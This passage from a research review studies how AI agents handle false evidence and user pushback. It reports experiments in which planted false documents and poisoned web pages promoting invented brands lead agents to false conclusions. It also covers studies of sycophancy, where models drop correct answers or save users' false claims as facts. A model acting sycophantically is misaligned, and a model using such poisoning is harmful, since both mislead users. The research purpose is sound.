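The false review about Orison came from a trade publication. When the researchers presented the same claim as a tentative post on an anonymous forum, the share of solved tasks on which GPT-5.4 switched fell from 84.0% to 54.3%. Presenting it as an official audit report left the share almost unchanged, at 82.7%. A moderately respectable source was evidently enough to make the model switch about as often as an official one. The forum post's tentative wording may also explain some of the drop.

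Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open agent programs that write long reports, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three large open models. They counted how often the finished report endorsed a false conclusion. No report did so when the agents were given no false document, but an average of 54.7% did when they were given one. Adding more false documents made little difference, and the highest rate was 61.0%, with three.

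With up to three documents, the rate was 61.0% when they appeared to come from leading institutions and 46.2% when they appeared to come from obscure ones. Style had a larger effect, with rates ranging from 37.5% for social media posts to 61.0% for research papers, although both supported the same conclusion.

Google's Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to the institution, endorsing the false conclusion 54% of the time for leading institutions and 8% for obscure ones. However, the researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they gave it the documents as local files. An agent has some reason to trust files its user supplies, which may have raised the 54% figure.

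In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a model that wrote one new document for each search. To try to distinguish how trustworthy a document looks from whether it is true, they controlled separately whether it looked credible, was relevant and was accurate. They tested 12 systems, including GPT-5 mini and nano at three levels of effort and several small open agents.

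When every document was accurate but looked disreputable, the small open agent Search-R1 behaved as usual, and 78% to 80% of its answers were correct however bad the sources looked. GPT-5 mini became more cautious. At low effort, it declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it reached its limit of 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also searched for particular sites more often when the sources looked poor.

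Accuracy is a misleading measure here because the disreputable documents were correct. An agent that ignored the warning signs scored better than one that heeded them, but it would be misled by a disreputable page that was wrong.

The agents found false documents harder to resist than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, another small agent, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when every document was irrelevant but only 15.2% when every document was relevant and false. A false document supplies an answer, so the agent has less reason to search again or abstain than it does with an irrelevant one. Rousseau and colleagues returned one document per search, so the agents never saw two contradictory results side by side, which would have made the falsehood easier to notice.

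### When the document arrives

The clearest sign that further searching helps is that results changed when Zhu and colleagues varied the timing of the false documents. The agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared at the start of the research, 44.2% when they appeared in the middle, and 85.5% when they appeared after the last search.

When agents read the false document early, their later research roughly halved its effect, but two in five reports still reached a false conclusion. The agents may have found better evidence, or they may have dropped the document when condensing their notes. The second possibility is less reassuring because condensing can lose true evidence as easily as false.

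Zhu and colleagues also tried two remedies on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported them. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Each range in the table runs from the best of the three models to the worst.

| Remedy | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
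| None | 60–76 |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57 |
| Checking agent afterwards | 20–58 |
| Both | 15–62 |

Using both remedies worked best for two of the three models, but for Intern-S1-Pro it did slightly worse than either remedy alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. A checker with access to different sources might do better.

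All three models in the agents could recognise the documents as misleading. Before the experiment, they and two other models, all with web search, checked whether each document's claims were true, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five judged false. Yet the three models often accepted the false claims while writing a report on something else. Ahdritz and Kleiman found the same gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement when no searching was involved.

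### Were the false documents unfairly direct or prominent?

These tests arguably give the false document an unfair advantage. In *DRNOISE*, it answers the question in one sentence, while the correct answer is spread across several records. It also repeats the question's terms, which helps a search engine find it.

Directness explains a large part of the effect. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, the share of solved tasks on which GPT-5.4 switched fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. That is still far too high, because the agent now had one direct statement on each side and could have used the other set of records to work out which was right. Choosing between the two statements at random would have given the false answer half the time, so the agent did only somewhat better than chance. In the question about the fine, several accurate articles stated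 the true figure directly, and models still followed the false one.

A false document's position in the search results seems to matter little, at least among results that the agent sees. Shah and Ozgur suspected that agents rely too heavily on the top result, but they always placed the false article first, so they couldn't test this. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found that agents endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports with the false documents at the top of the results, 65.5% with them spread through the list and 64.5% with them at the bottom. These lists had about ten results, so the finding doesn't extend to a page that an ordinary search would rank hundredth.

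A stronger form of the objection is that such documents may be rare. A trade magazine that names the best supplier is usually right, so an agent that relies on it will usually be right too, with much less effort. GPT-5.4's fall from 81.7% to 15.7% measures what happens when a relevant false document exists and the search finds it, not how often the agent is wrong in ordinary use. The chatbots in NPR's live test debunked most of the false stories, but people had often published corrections for them to find. A false claim about a minor supplier is unlikely to attract a fact-checker, so the artificial test may be closer to what happens on obscure questions.

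### Newer models

GPT-5.4's results may not hold for its successors. GPT-6 Sol acted on its judgement of sources far more consistently in Zhang, Jiang and Lu's test, so it would probably do better with the supplier records too.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on shopping questions, using several models newer than GPT-5.4. The attack was broader than a single false document, with 770 false pages promoting invented brands in a collection that also held about 72,000 real pages. In one version the false pages only asserted a claim, and in another they appeared to offer evidence for it. The table shows, for three of the agents, the percentage of times each recommended an invented brand after seeing it.

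| Model | Bare claim | Apparent support | Bare claim, cautious prompt | Apparent support, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |

The cautious prompt helped Kimi K3 and Claude considerably but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten models, it increased token use by about a quarter and made the answers slightly less useful.

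Bi and colleagues also compared searching in several steps with a single search followed by a forced answer, using Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Both models recommended invented brands less often when they could search in steps. The improvement remained when the researchers counted only questions where both versions of the agent had seen the false pages, so it didn't come only from avoiding them. However, the agents became little better at explaining what was wrong with the pages.

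The agents seldom used that freedom to check a suspicious brand. They looked for and read independent evidence about it in roughly 2% of runs without the cautious prompt and 17% with it. In 23 runs with the prompt, the agent first accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence, and it reversed its judgment in 17 of them. That proportion is very uncertain with so few cases, but it suggests that getting agents to check is at least as much of a problem as getting them to accept the result.

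In a small experiment reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and gave it a record with the wrong code. The model could abstain, but it gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Nothing in the conversation contradicted the record, so believing it was not an obvious mistake.

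In a separate run, the model also had a tool that returned the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 trials and was right every time, including the 96 in which the record was wrong. The prompt drew attention to the tool, which was always reliable, so checking was about as easy as it can be. In the stopping model, m was 1 and s was 0. An agent looking into Orison's deliveries, by contrast, has to find the records itself and decide to keep going after each one.

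## What happens when the user disputes a correct answer

If an agent finds the correct answer, 1971, but drops it because the user insists on 1962, the search has not improved its final answer. Researchers usually trace this behaviour to preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree, even with false statements.

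Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They used three small open models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. A model first learns to continue text, which makes it a base model, then learns to imitate example answers, and then goes through preference training. If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at that last stage.

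Three tests measured sycophancy. The first counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer when the user disputes its correct answers about mathematics and medicine, starting with plain disagreement and building up to a supporting citation. The second counts how often the model sides with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct advice. The table gives the scores in percent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

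| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed facts | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Disputed facts | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Disputed facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
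| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. On disputed facts, it lowered the score for the other two models. The base models switched to wrong answers most often, but their scores are the least reliable because they also produced many malformed replies.

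The evidence from training data is more mixed. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Example answers and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers. Within the preference data, however, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, as the usual account predicts.

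Larger commercial models had also written many of the example answers. Those models had been through preference training, so human approval may have shaped the small models indirectly. The study is good evidence that the preference stage is not the only cause, but it can't rule out that human preferences contributed.

An earlier result shows why the intermediate copies matter. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave models a position to defend in a debate and had the user disagree. In five of six pairs, the chat version held its position less often than the base version. For instance, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B held its position 94% of the time, and the chat version 45%. But a chat model has usually been through both later stages, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

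### The same false claim from different speakers

If models give way mainly to please the user, a false claim should have much less effect when someone else makes it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, and added one sentence in favour of a plausible wrong option. They kept the option the same and changed who endorsed it:

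- the user ("I believe the answer is…")
- someone with no stated expertise, such as a friend
- a professor or other expert
- a textbook, encyclopedia or peer-reviewed reference
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model had called

All of these moved the models towards the wrong answer. Credible sources moved them far more often than the user did, and the tool was among the most persuasive. The user had somewhat more influence than the friend. The pattern was similar when the claim came as a challenge after the model had answered.

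A wrong answer that a user merely attributed to a tool swayed most models nearly as much as one the tool itself returned. This is a practical weakness because anyone can type "the database says 1962".

The researchers also described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the figure rose, which is sensible. Suppose a model gives 1971 a probability of 80% and 1962 the other 20%, and a source that is right 90% of the time says 1962. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

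P(1962) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

A model that favors 1971 and gives 1962 a 20% chance should switch to 1962 if a source that is right 90% of the time supports it. If the source is right only half the time, the probability of 1962 stays at 20%, and if it is right 20% of the time, the probability falls to 6%. A model that starts out 97% sure of 1971 should keep its answer even against the 90% source, because the probability of 1962 would rise to only 22%. Shapira and colleagues found that models defer more to more reliable sources, but they didn't establish that deference rises by the right amount.

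In another version, the user endorsed one wrong answer and a source endorsed a different one. When the models changed their answer, they chose the more credible source's answer over the user's, often by a large margin. Models also favour credible sources when two documents disagree, so they seem to treat a user's claim partly as another, fairly weak piece of evidence.

The user might still influence the models as the reader of the answer. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases they said the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The models correctly answered questions about these instructions and used them in a separate task where the audience affected the best choice, which shows that they had understood them.

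This is good evidence that the models weren't calculating how to please a particular reader. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because training on approval could make models agree out of habit, even when nobody is there to approve.

### Less sycophantic, or just more stubborn

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on most sycophancy tests. Shapira and colleagues therefore made half of the questions in their comparison ones that the models had first got wrong, and for these they had the user or a credible source suggest the correct answer.

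Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. If correct and false suggestions count equally, Opus accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Opus is harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Its rates for users and credible sources differ by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet, so its lower sycophancy score doesn't mean it is better at telling strong support from weak.

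Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within each model. They made models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

To see whether the two behaviours share internal machinery, the researchers removed a few of the numbers, called weights, that a model learns in training. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two older small models whose weights are public:

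1. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested another or expressed doubt.
2. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if the weight were zero.
3. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained to zero, about one in ten million.

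The estimate in the second step uses the loss ℓ, which is larger when the model finds a reply less likely. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

For example, if a weight w is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit that w rises, removing w raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the sycophantic reply less likely.

The change worked on new questions and new kinds of pressure. When the user pushed back after an answer, the rate at which Llama gave way fell from 85% to 49%, and Qwen's rate fell from 38% to 15%. Scores on general tests changed little. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

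But none of the examples used to choose the weights involved a credible source, and the models became less responsive to credible sources too. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the model gives that answer).

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
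| User states the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source states a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source states the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama's response to false claims from the user fell by 35%, while its response to correct information from reliable sources fell by 53%. Qwen's results were better, with falls of 42% and 25% respectively. Both models became less responsive to correct information, but the size of that loss evidently isn't fixed.

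When the researchers chose the 1,000 weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave a 70 to 85% match, so the two behaviours partly overlap. The pruning had no consistent effect on flattery about a user's work or on social sycophancy, which may need separate remedies.

### When a challenge makes answers better

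Pushback can make a model abandon a right answer, but it can also prompt the model to find its own mistake. Lee (2026) measured both effects in *Room to Reconsider*. The cave rate k is the share of right answers that a model abandons after a challenge. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with the right one.

If a is the share of questions the model first answers correctly, the challenge loses a · k of all answers and gains (1 − a) · c. The change in accuracy is

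Δ = (1 − a) · c − a · k

Accuracy rises when (1 − a) · c is greater than a · k. Adding a · c to both sides gives c > a · (c + k), so a challenge helps only if

a < c / (c + k)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A model that starts above it has too many right answers to lose.

Lee asked multiple-choice questions and read the model's first choice without letting it reason. The user then objected without naming another answer, saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply in up to 96 or 1,024 tokens before giving its final choice.

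Qwen3-4B initially answered 65.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the short-reply test. Its cave rate was 8.4% and its correction rate 12.3%, so its break-even accuracy was 59.4%. Out of 1,000 questions, it lost about 55 right answers and corrected 42 wrong ones, a net loss of 13. With long replies, it started at 66.0%, lost 90 right answers and corrected 147 wrong ones, a net gain of 57. The table shows these and other results in percent, except for the last column, which is in points.

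| Model and questions | Reply limit | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 59.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | 76.1 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | 62.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | 77.4 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 93.2 | +3.9 |
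| OLMo-2-7B, science | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 74.2 | −1.2 |

The small losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B could be due to chance. The gains for the Qwen models are less likely to be, but these models still abandoned correct answers when they could write longer replies. On the general questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned more correct answers with longer replies than with shorter ones, including 11% of those it had given with at least 90% confidence. It still gained overall because it corrected many more wrong answers.

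Some of that gain probably comes from reasoning rather than the challenge. The models gave their first answer immediately, so the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. A model that had already reasoned, or looked up the answer, would have fewer easy mistakes left to find.

The formula is also less encouraging for accurate systems. If a model with search is right 95% of the time, as GPT-5-thinking was on short factual questions, its correction rate has to be at least 19 times its cave rate for a challenge to help. Even with a cave rate of only 2%, it would have to correct at least 38% of its errors.

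### Naming another answer or only expressing doubt

The user in Lee's study never suggested an answer, while most of the claims in Shapira and colleagues' tests suggested one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared the two kinds of challenge directly. The table covers Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on 200 trivia questions without answer options. The model first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

| User's message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
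|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a false answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a false one | 0 | 30 |

When the user stated an answer, the model moved toward it, whether or not it was true. When the user objected without offering an answer, the model mostly abandoned its own answer without finding a better one. In Lee's terms, the cave rate (right answers abandoned) was 60% and the correction rate (wrong answers fixed) was 15%, so these objections lower accuracy whenever the model starts above the break-even point of 20%. Ten right answers were marked as lost after the user stated the correct answer, but most of these are probably scoring errors.

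Tran's models gave up correct answers at a far higher rate than any Lee found. They gave short answers with no room to reason, and they had no list of options, which left many more wrong answers to switch to. The two studies also used different models, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

In this test, the model gave up 30 correct answers when the user asserted a false answer and added "that's wrong", compared with 77 when the user gave only the false answer. Explicitly rejecting the model's answer doesn't seem to be what makes pushback work.

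A model also processes the two kinds of challenge through partly different internal pathways. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They ran each question with and without a false opinion from the user. They then copied the activity of one head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

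In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. A small group of early attention heads carried the opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named an option by letter or described it in other words, and whether the opinion came with the question or after the answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the heads specific to this challenge seemed to suppress the original answer, which fits Tran's finding that challenges offering no alternative destabilize a model's answer without favoring another.

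Disabling a few of the opinion heads prevented most cases of Llama giving in to the user and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. But the user was always wrong in this test. The heads that carry a user's wrong suggestions very likely carry correct ones too, so disabling them may have the same drawback as removing weights.

### Whether caving can fall without losing corrections

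Shapira and colleagues conclude that reducing sycophancy risks making models less open to correction. Lee argues that this link results partly from not letting models finish their reasoning.

Lee's evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity after the challenge and before the reply. Lee trained it on wrong answers to predict which ones the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. If both changes came from one general readiness to switch, the probe should work on right answers too.

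With short replies, the model's activity before it replied predicted to a degree whether it would abandon its answer. For Qwen3-4B, the prediction ranked an abandoned answer above a kept one 59 to 67% of the time, depending on the layer, where guessing would give 50%. With long replies, it did so 41 to 49% of the time. The activity before the reply is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model writes afterwards. At least in these models, room to reason seems to separate caving from self-correction.

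Lee didn't find a way to reduce caving without also reducing corrections. When Lee added a pattern of activity that favoured keeping the original answer to Qwen3-4B, the cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. To limit costs, Lee ran such tests only with immediate answers or, for one model, replies of up to 256 tokens, so it is unknown whether the same intervention would preserve corrections in long replies.

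The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Shapira and colleagues asked models to return only the letter of an option, and Lee also finds that caving and correction rise and fall together when replies are short. They differ over whether this link holds when models reason at greater length. Lee has some evidence that it doesn't, but only from models of up to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a laptop, and only for challenges that don't name an answer. Shapira and colleagues tested much stronger models, but didn't let them reason in their replies. The obvious next step would be to repeat their comparison of Opus and Sonnet with full replies.

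Lee also tried to strengthen the model's answer only when it was probably right. This would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right, but it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points using the model's own signals. Much of the difficulty is that a model's own signals don't identify its correct answers reliably enough, and outside evidence could help identify them.

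### Evidence in the context during pushback

When a user objects, a grounded agent can usually rely on the passage behind its answer as well as its memory, because the passage is still in the context. Shapira and colleagues, Lee and Tran didn't test a case in which a correct passage stays in the context while the user insists on a false answer. In the test that set a user against a credible source, both were wrong. The models preferred the source, which suggests that a visible record giving 1971 would help an agent keep its correct answer, but a user who claimed to have looked it up could weaken that advantage.

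Tran tested whether retrieved text corrects models' mistakes. For each question that four models had got wrong twice, the user gave the models one sentence from the documents. The highest-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76% of the errors, while the highest-ranked sentence without it corrected only 2 to 12%.

Sentences that didn't contain the answer also made the models abandon between 22% and 70% of their correct answers, depending on the model. An agent that responds to "No, it was 1962" by searching again and adding the top result to its context could therefore abandon a correct answer because of a passage that doesn't mention the opening year.

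Tran suggests checking that a passage contains an answer before using it as a correction. This is easy in an experiment, where the right answer is known. A later test used a filter that checked for the model's own answer, and it repaired only 2 to 12% of errors. In the museum example, this filter would keep passages that mention 1971 and discard one that correctly gave another year. It seems safer to quote the record that supports 1971 and ask the user where 1962 comes from.

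### Prompts against sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but this can backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models questions such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that pushed towards yes or no. Their score compares how often the model says yes under each kind of push:

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | pushed towards yes) / P(yes | pushed towards no) ]

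A score of 0 means the push has no effect, and a score of 1 means the model says yes ten times as often when pushed that way. A plain instruction against sycophancy only partly helped some models, made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and made two Claude models more inclined to disagree with the user.

A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked better. In each example, the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answered from general knowledge, and then made a final choice. When the user's remarks sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B remained somewhat sycophantic, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further against the user.

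This may avoid the trade-off, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to actual evidence when given the longer prompt. But Bhalla and Gligorić checked this with only one model, on questions with no agreed right answer. The prompt also let models reason, whereas the original test allowed a single token, so part of the gain may come from the reasoning.

A prompt that reduces caving can also make a model worse at ordinary questions. One prompt that Shapira and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B reduced the rate of caving to pushback from 83% to 8% on a set of science questions. The same prompt lowered accuracy from 57% to 36% on a broad test of academic knowledge with no user pressure, a loss that a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

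Hong and colleagues had models reason as a third person called Andrew. In debates, this let Qwen2.5-7B hold its position for 4.02 of 5 turns, up from 0.83. It made little difference for that model when the user's questions contained a false assumption, a situation closer to a dispute about a fact.

### When the agent writes the claim down

When an agent gives in to a user's claim and records it in its notes, the effects can last. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, the user made a doubtful claim during one chat. Three related questions followed in a new chat, with only the agent's notes carried over.

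In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and recommended keeping everything, using a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent noted that the user preferred this method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, the agent told the client to use it to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the saved claims may have been more persuasive to begin with. But the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, which suggests that saving the claim causes much of the increase.

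Newer models fail less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% with GPT-5.5 and 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, saving a claim still raised the rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

Mao and colleagues then tried to undo the damage with MiniMax-M3. The table gives failure rates in percent for later questions on the same subject.

| Correction between the chats | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
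|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| User takes the claim back | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Agent must treat every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Taking the claim back in conversation helped least, perhaps because the agent could still read the old note in the next chat. Treating every note as unverified helped most, but it could also make the agent doubt accurate notes, which the test didn't measure. Firmly instructing the agent not to save such claims worked about as well as correcting the notes afterwards.

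The wording of an agent's note also affects its later answers. In 38.8% of runs, the agents saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a settled fact or a standing rule, and in 25.0% the note left out who had made it. The agents' later answers agreed with the claim most often when the note had given it this extra authority. The claims were mostly opinions and preferences, which an agent often has good reason to remember, but a disputed fact needs more care. If a user says a museum opened in 1962 and the museum's records give 1971, a note with both dates and their sources lets the agent check which is right in a later chat. If the note gives only 1962, the agent can later mistake the user's error for evidence.

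## The GRACE experiment: choosing between context and memory with a stated prior

When an agent's search results contradict what its model learned in training, the agent needs a way to choose between them. Most published methods decide in advance which source to favour. TruthfulRAG, for instance, steers the model towards the retrieved evidence, while others start from the model's memory. Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed preference suits every system, because the better choice depends on how often the supplied context is right.

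In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave three open models true documents about questions the models had answered wrongly from memory. The models kept their wrong answers only 0.1 to 6.2% of the time, and following the context usually made them right. Sun and colleagues instead told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

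### When to answer and when to abstain

Pham Van and Tran give a system one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer, and give nothing for abstaining. If q is the probability that an answer is right, giving it has an expected score of

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

This is above zero only when q is more than one half. The system should therefore give its most probable answer if that answer's probability exceeds 50%, and abstain otherwise. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the Harbour Museum opened in 1971. Answering "1971" then scores 0.2 points on average. If the chances are 40% for 1971, 35% for 1962 and 25% for some other year, 1971 is still the best guess, but giving it loses 0.2 points on average.

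The threshold rises with the harm an error does. If a wrong answer loses c points instead of one, answering raises the expected score only when q is greater than c / (1 + c). The threshold is 80% if an error is four times as bad as a right answer is good, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad.

### Why a fixed rule gives a straight line

Let π be the share of contexts that are right, among those that give an answer at all. It is a prior, meaning a probability the system starts from before it looks at a particular question. A fixed rule is any procedure that ignores π. Its average score is

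S(π) = π · S(right contexts) + (1 − π) · S(wrong contexts)

which is a straight line when plotted against π.

From here on, scores are right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. A rule that follows the context might score +70 when the context is right and −65 when it is wrong. If π is the share of contexts that are right, the rule's average score is 135π − 65, which is zero when π is about 48%. A rule that ignores the context and answers from memory, getting 60 questions right and 40 wrong, would score +20 regardless of the context.

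| Share of contexts that are right | Follow the context | Answer from memory | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −51.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | −31.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 36.3 | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| 90% | 56.5 | 20.0 | 56.5 |

An operator who knows the share can switch rules at 63%, where the two lines cross. The line for the last column is flat and then bends upwards. More rules add more upward bends, so the best attainable score is a convex curve. A fixed rule can match that curve where it is the best choice, but it lies below the curve everywhere else.

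The argument assumes that systems differ only in π, so false contexts are equally convincing in all of them. If one collection contains obvious jokes and another contains careful forgeries, the line itself changes.

### What the size of a disagreement leaves out

The prior is only a starting point. When exactly one of the two sources is right, Bayes' rule gives

odds for the context = prior odds × P(evidence | context right) / P(evidence | memory right)

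Suppose the context has been right in two-thirds of such conflicts, so the prior odds are 2 to 1 in its favor. The system queries the model for the opening year six times, and the model returns 1962 every time. If that result is three times as likely when the model's memory is right as when the context is right, the odds for the context fall to 2 to 3, and 1962 has a 60% chance of being correct.

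Evidence that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds where they were. Pham Van and Tran argue that the size of a disagreement is evidence of this useless kind, although some methods rely on it. These methods belong to a family called contrastive decoding. They calculate the probability p of each possible next word with the context and without it, and then amplify the difference:

new weight = p(with) · [p(with) / p(without)]^α

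If the context raises 1971 from 20% to 60%, with 1962 taking the rest, an α of 1 raises it further, to 90%.

Context-aware decoding (CAD) uses a fixed α. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) set α for each word to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the model's probabilities are with and without the context. They assumed that a larger divergence calls for more reliance on the context. In the example, the divergence is about 0.09, and 1971 ends up at 64%. But the divergence would be the same if the two sets of probabilities were swapped, so it can't show whether the context has corrected the model or misled it.

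AdaCAD did well in its developers' tests, raising the accuracy of Llama3-8B on one of them, NQ-SWAP, from 47.8% to 62.3%. However, the passages in NQ-SWAP have a different name in place of the true answer, and that name counts as correct, so a method gets credit for following a false passage.

The divergence could still be useful even though its formula is symmetric. For example, false contexts might tend to cause larger divergences than true ones. Testing this requires researchers to know separately what is in the model's memory, what is in the context and what is true.

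### One question, four graphs

Pham Van and Tran built such a test, called GRACE, from an existing set of questions and facts from Wikidata. One question asks which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital. Each question comes with four versions of a small knowledge graph:

- right, with the triple that leads to Victoria
- incomplete, with that triple removed
- wrong, with Western Australia in place of Victoria
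- contradictory, with both

An answer counts as correct only if it is true in the real world, regardless of what the graph contains. The main results cover 675 questions, or 2,700 cases. The models were Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Both are much weaker than the strongest current models. From memory alone, Qwen got 43.4% of the questions right and 44.6% wrong, so its memory couldn't always be trusted either.

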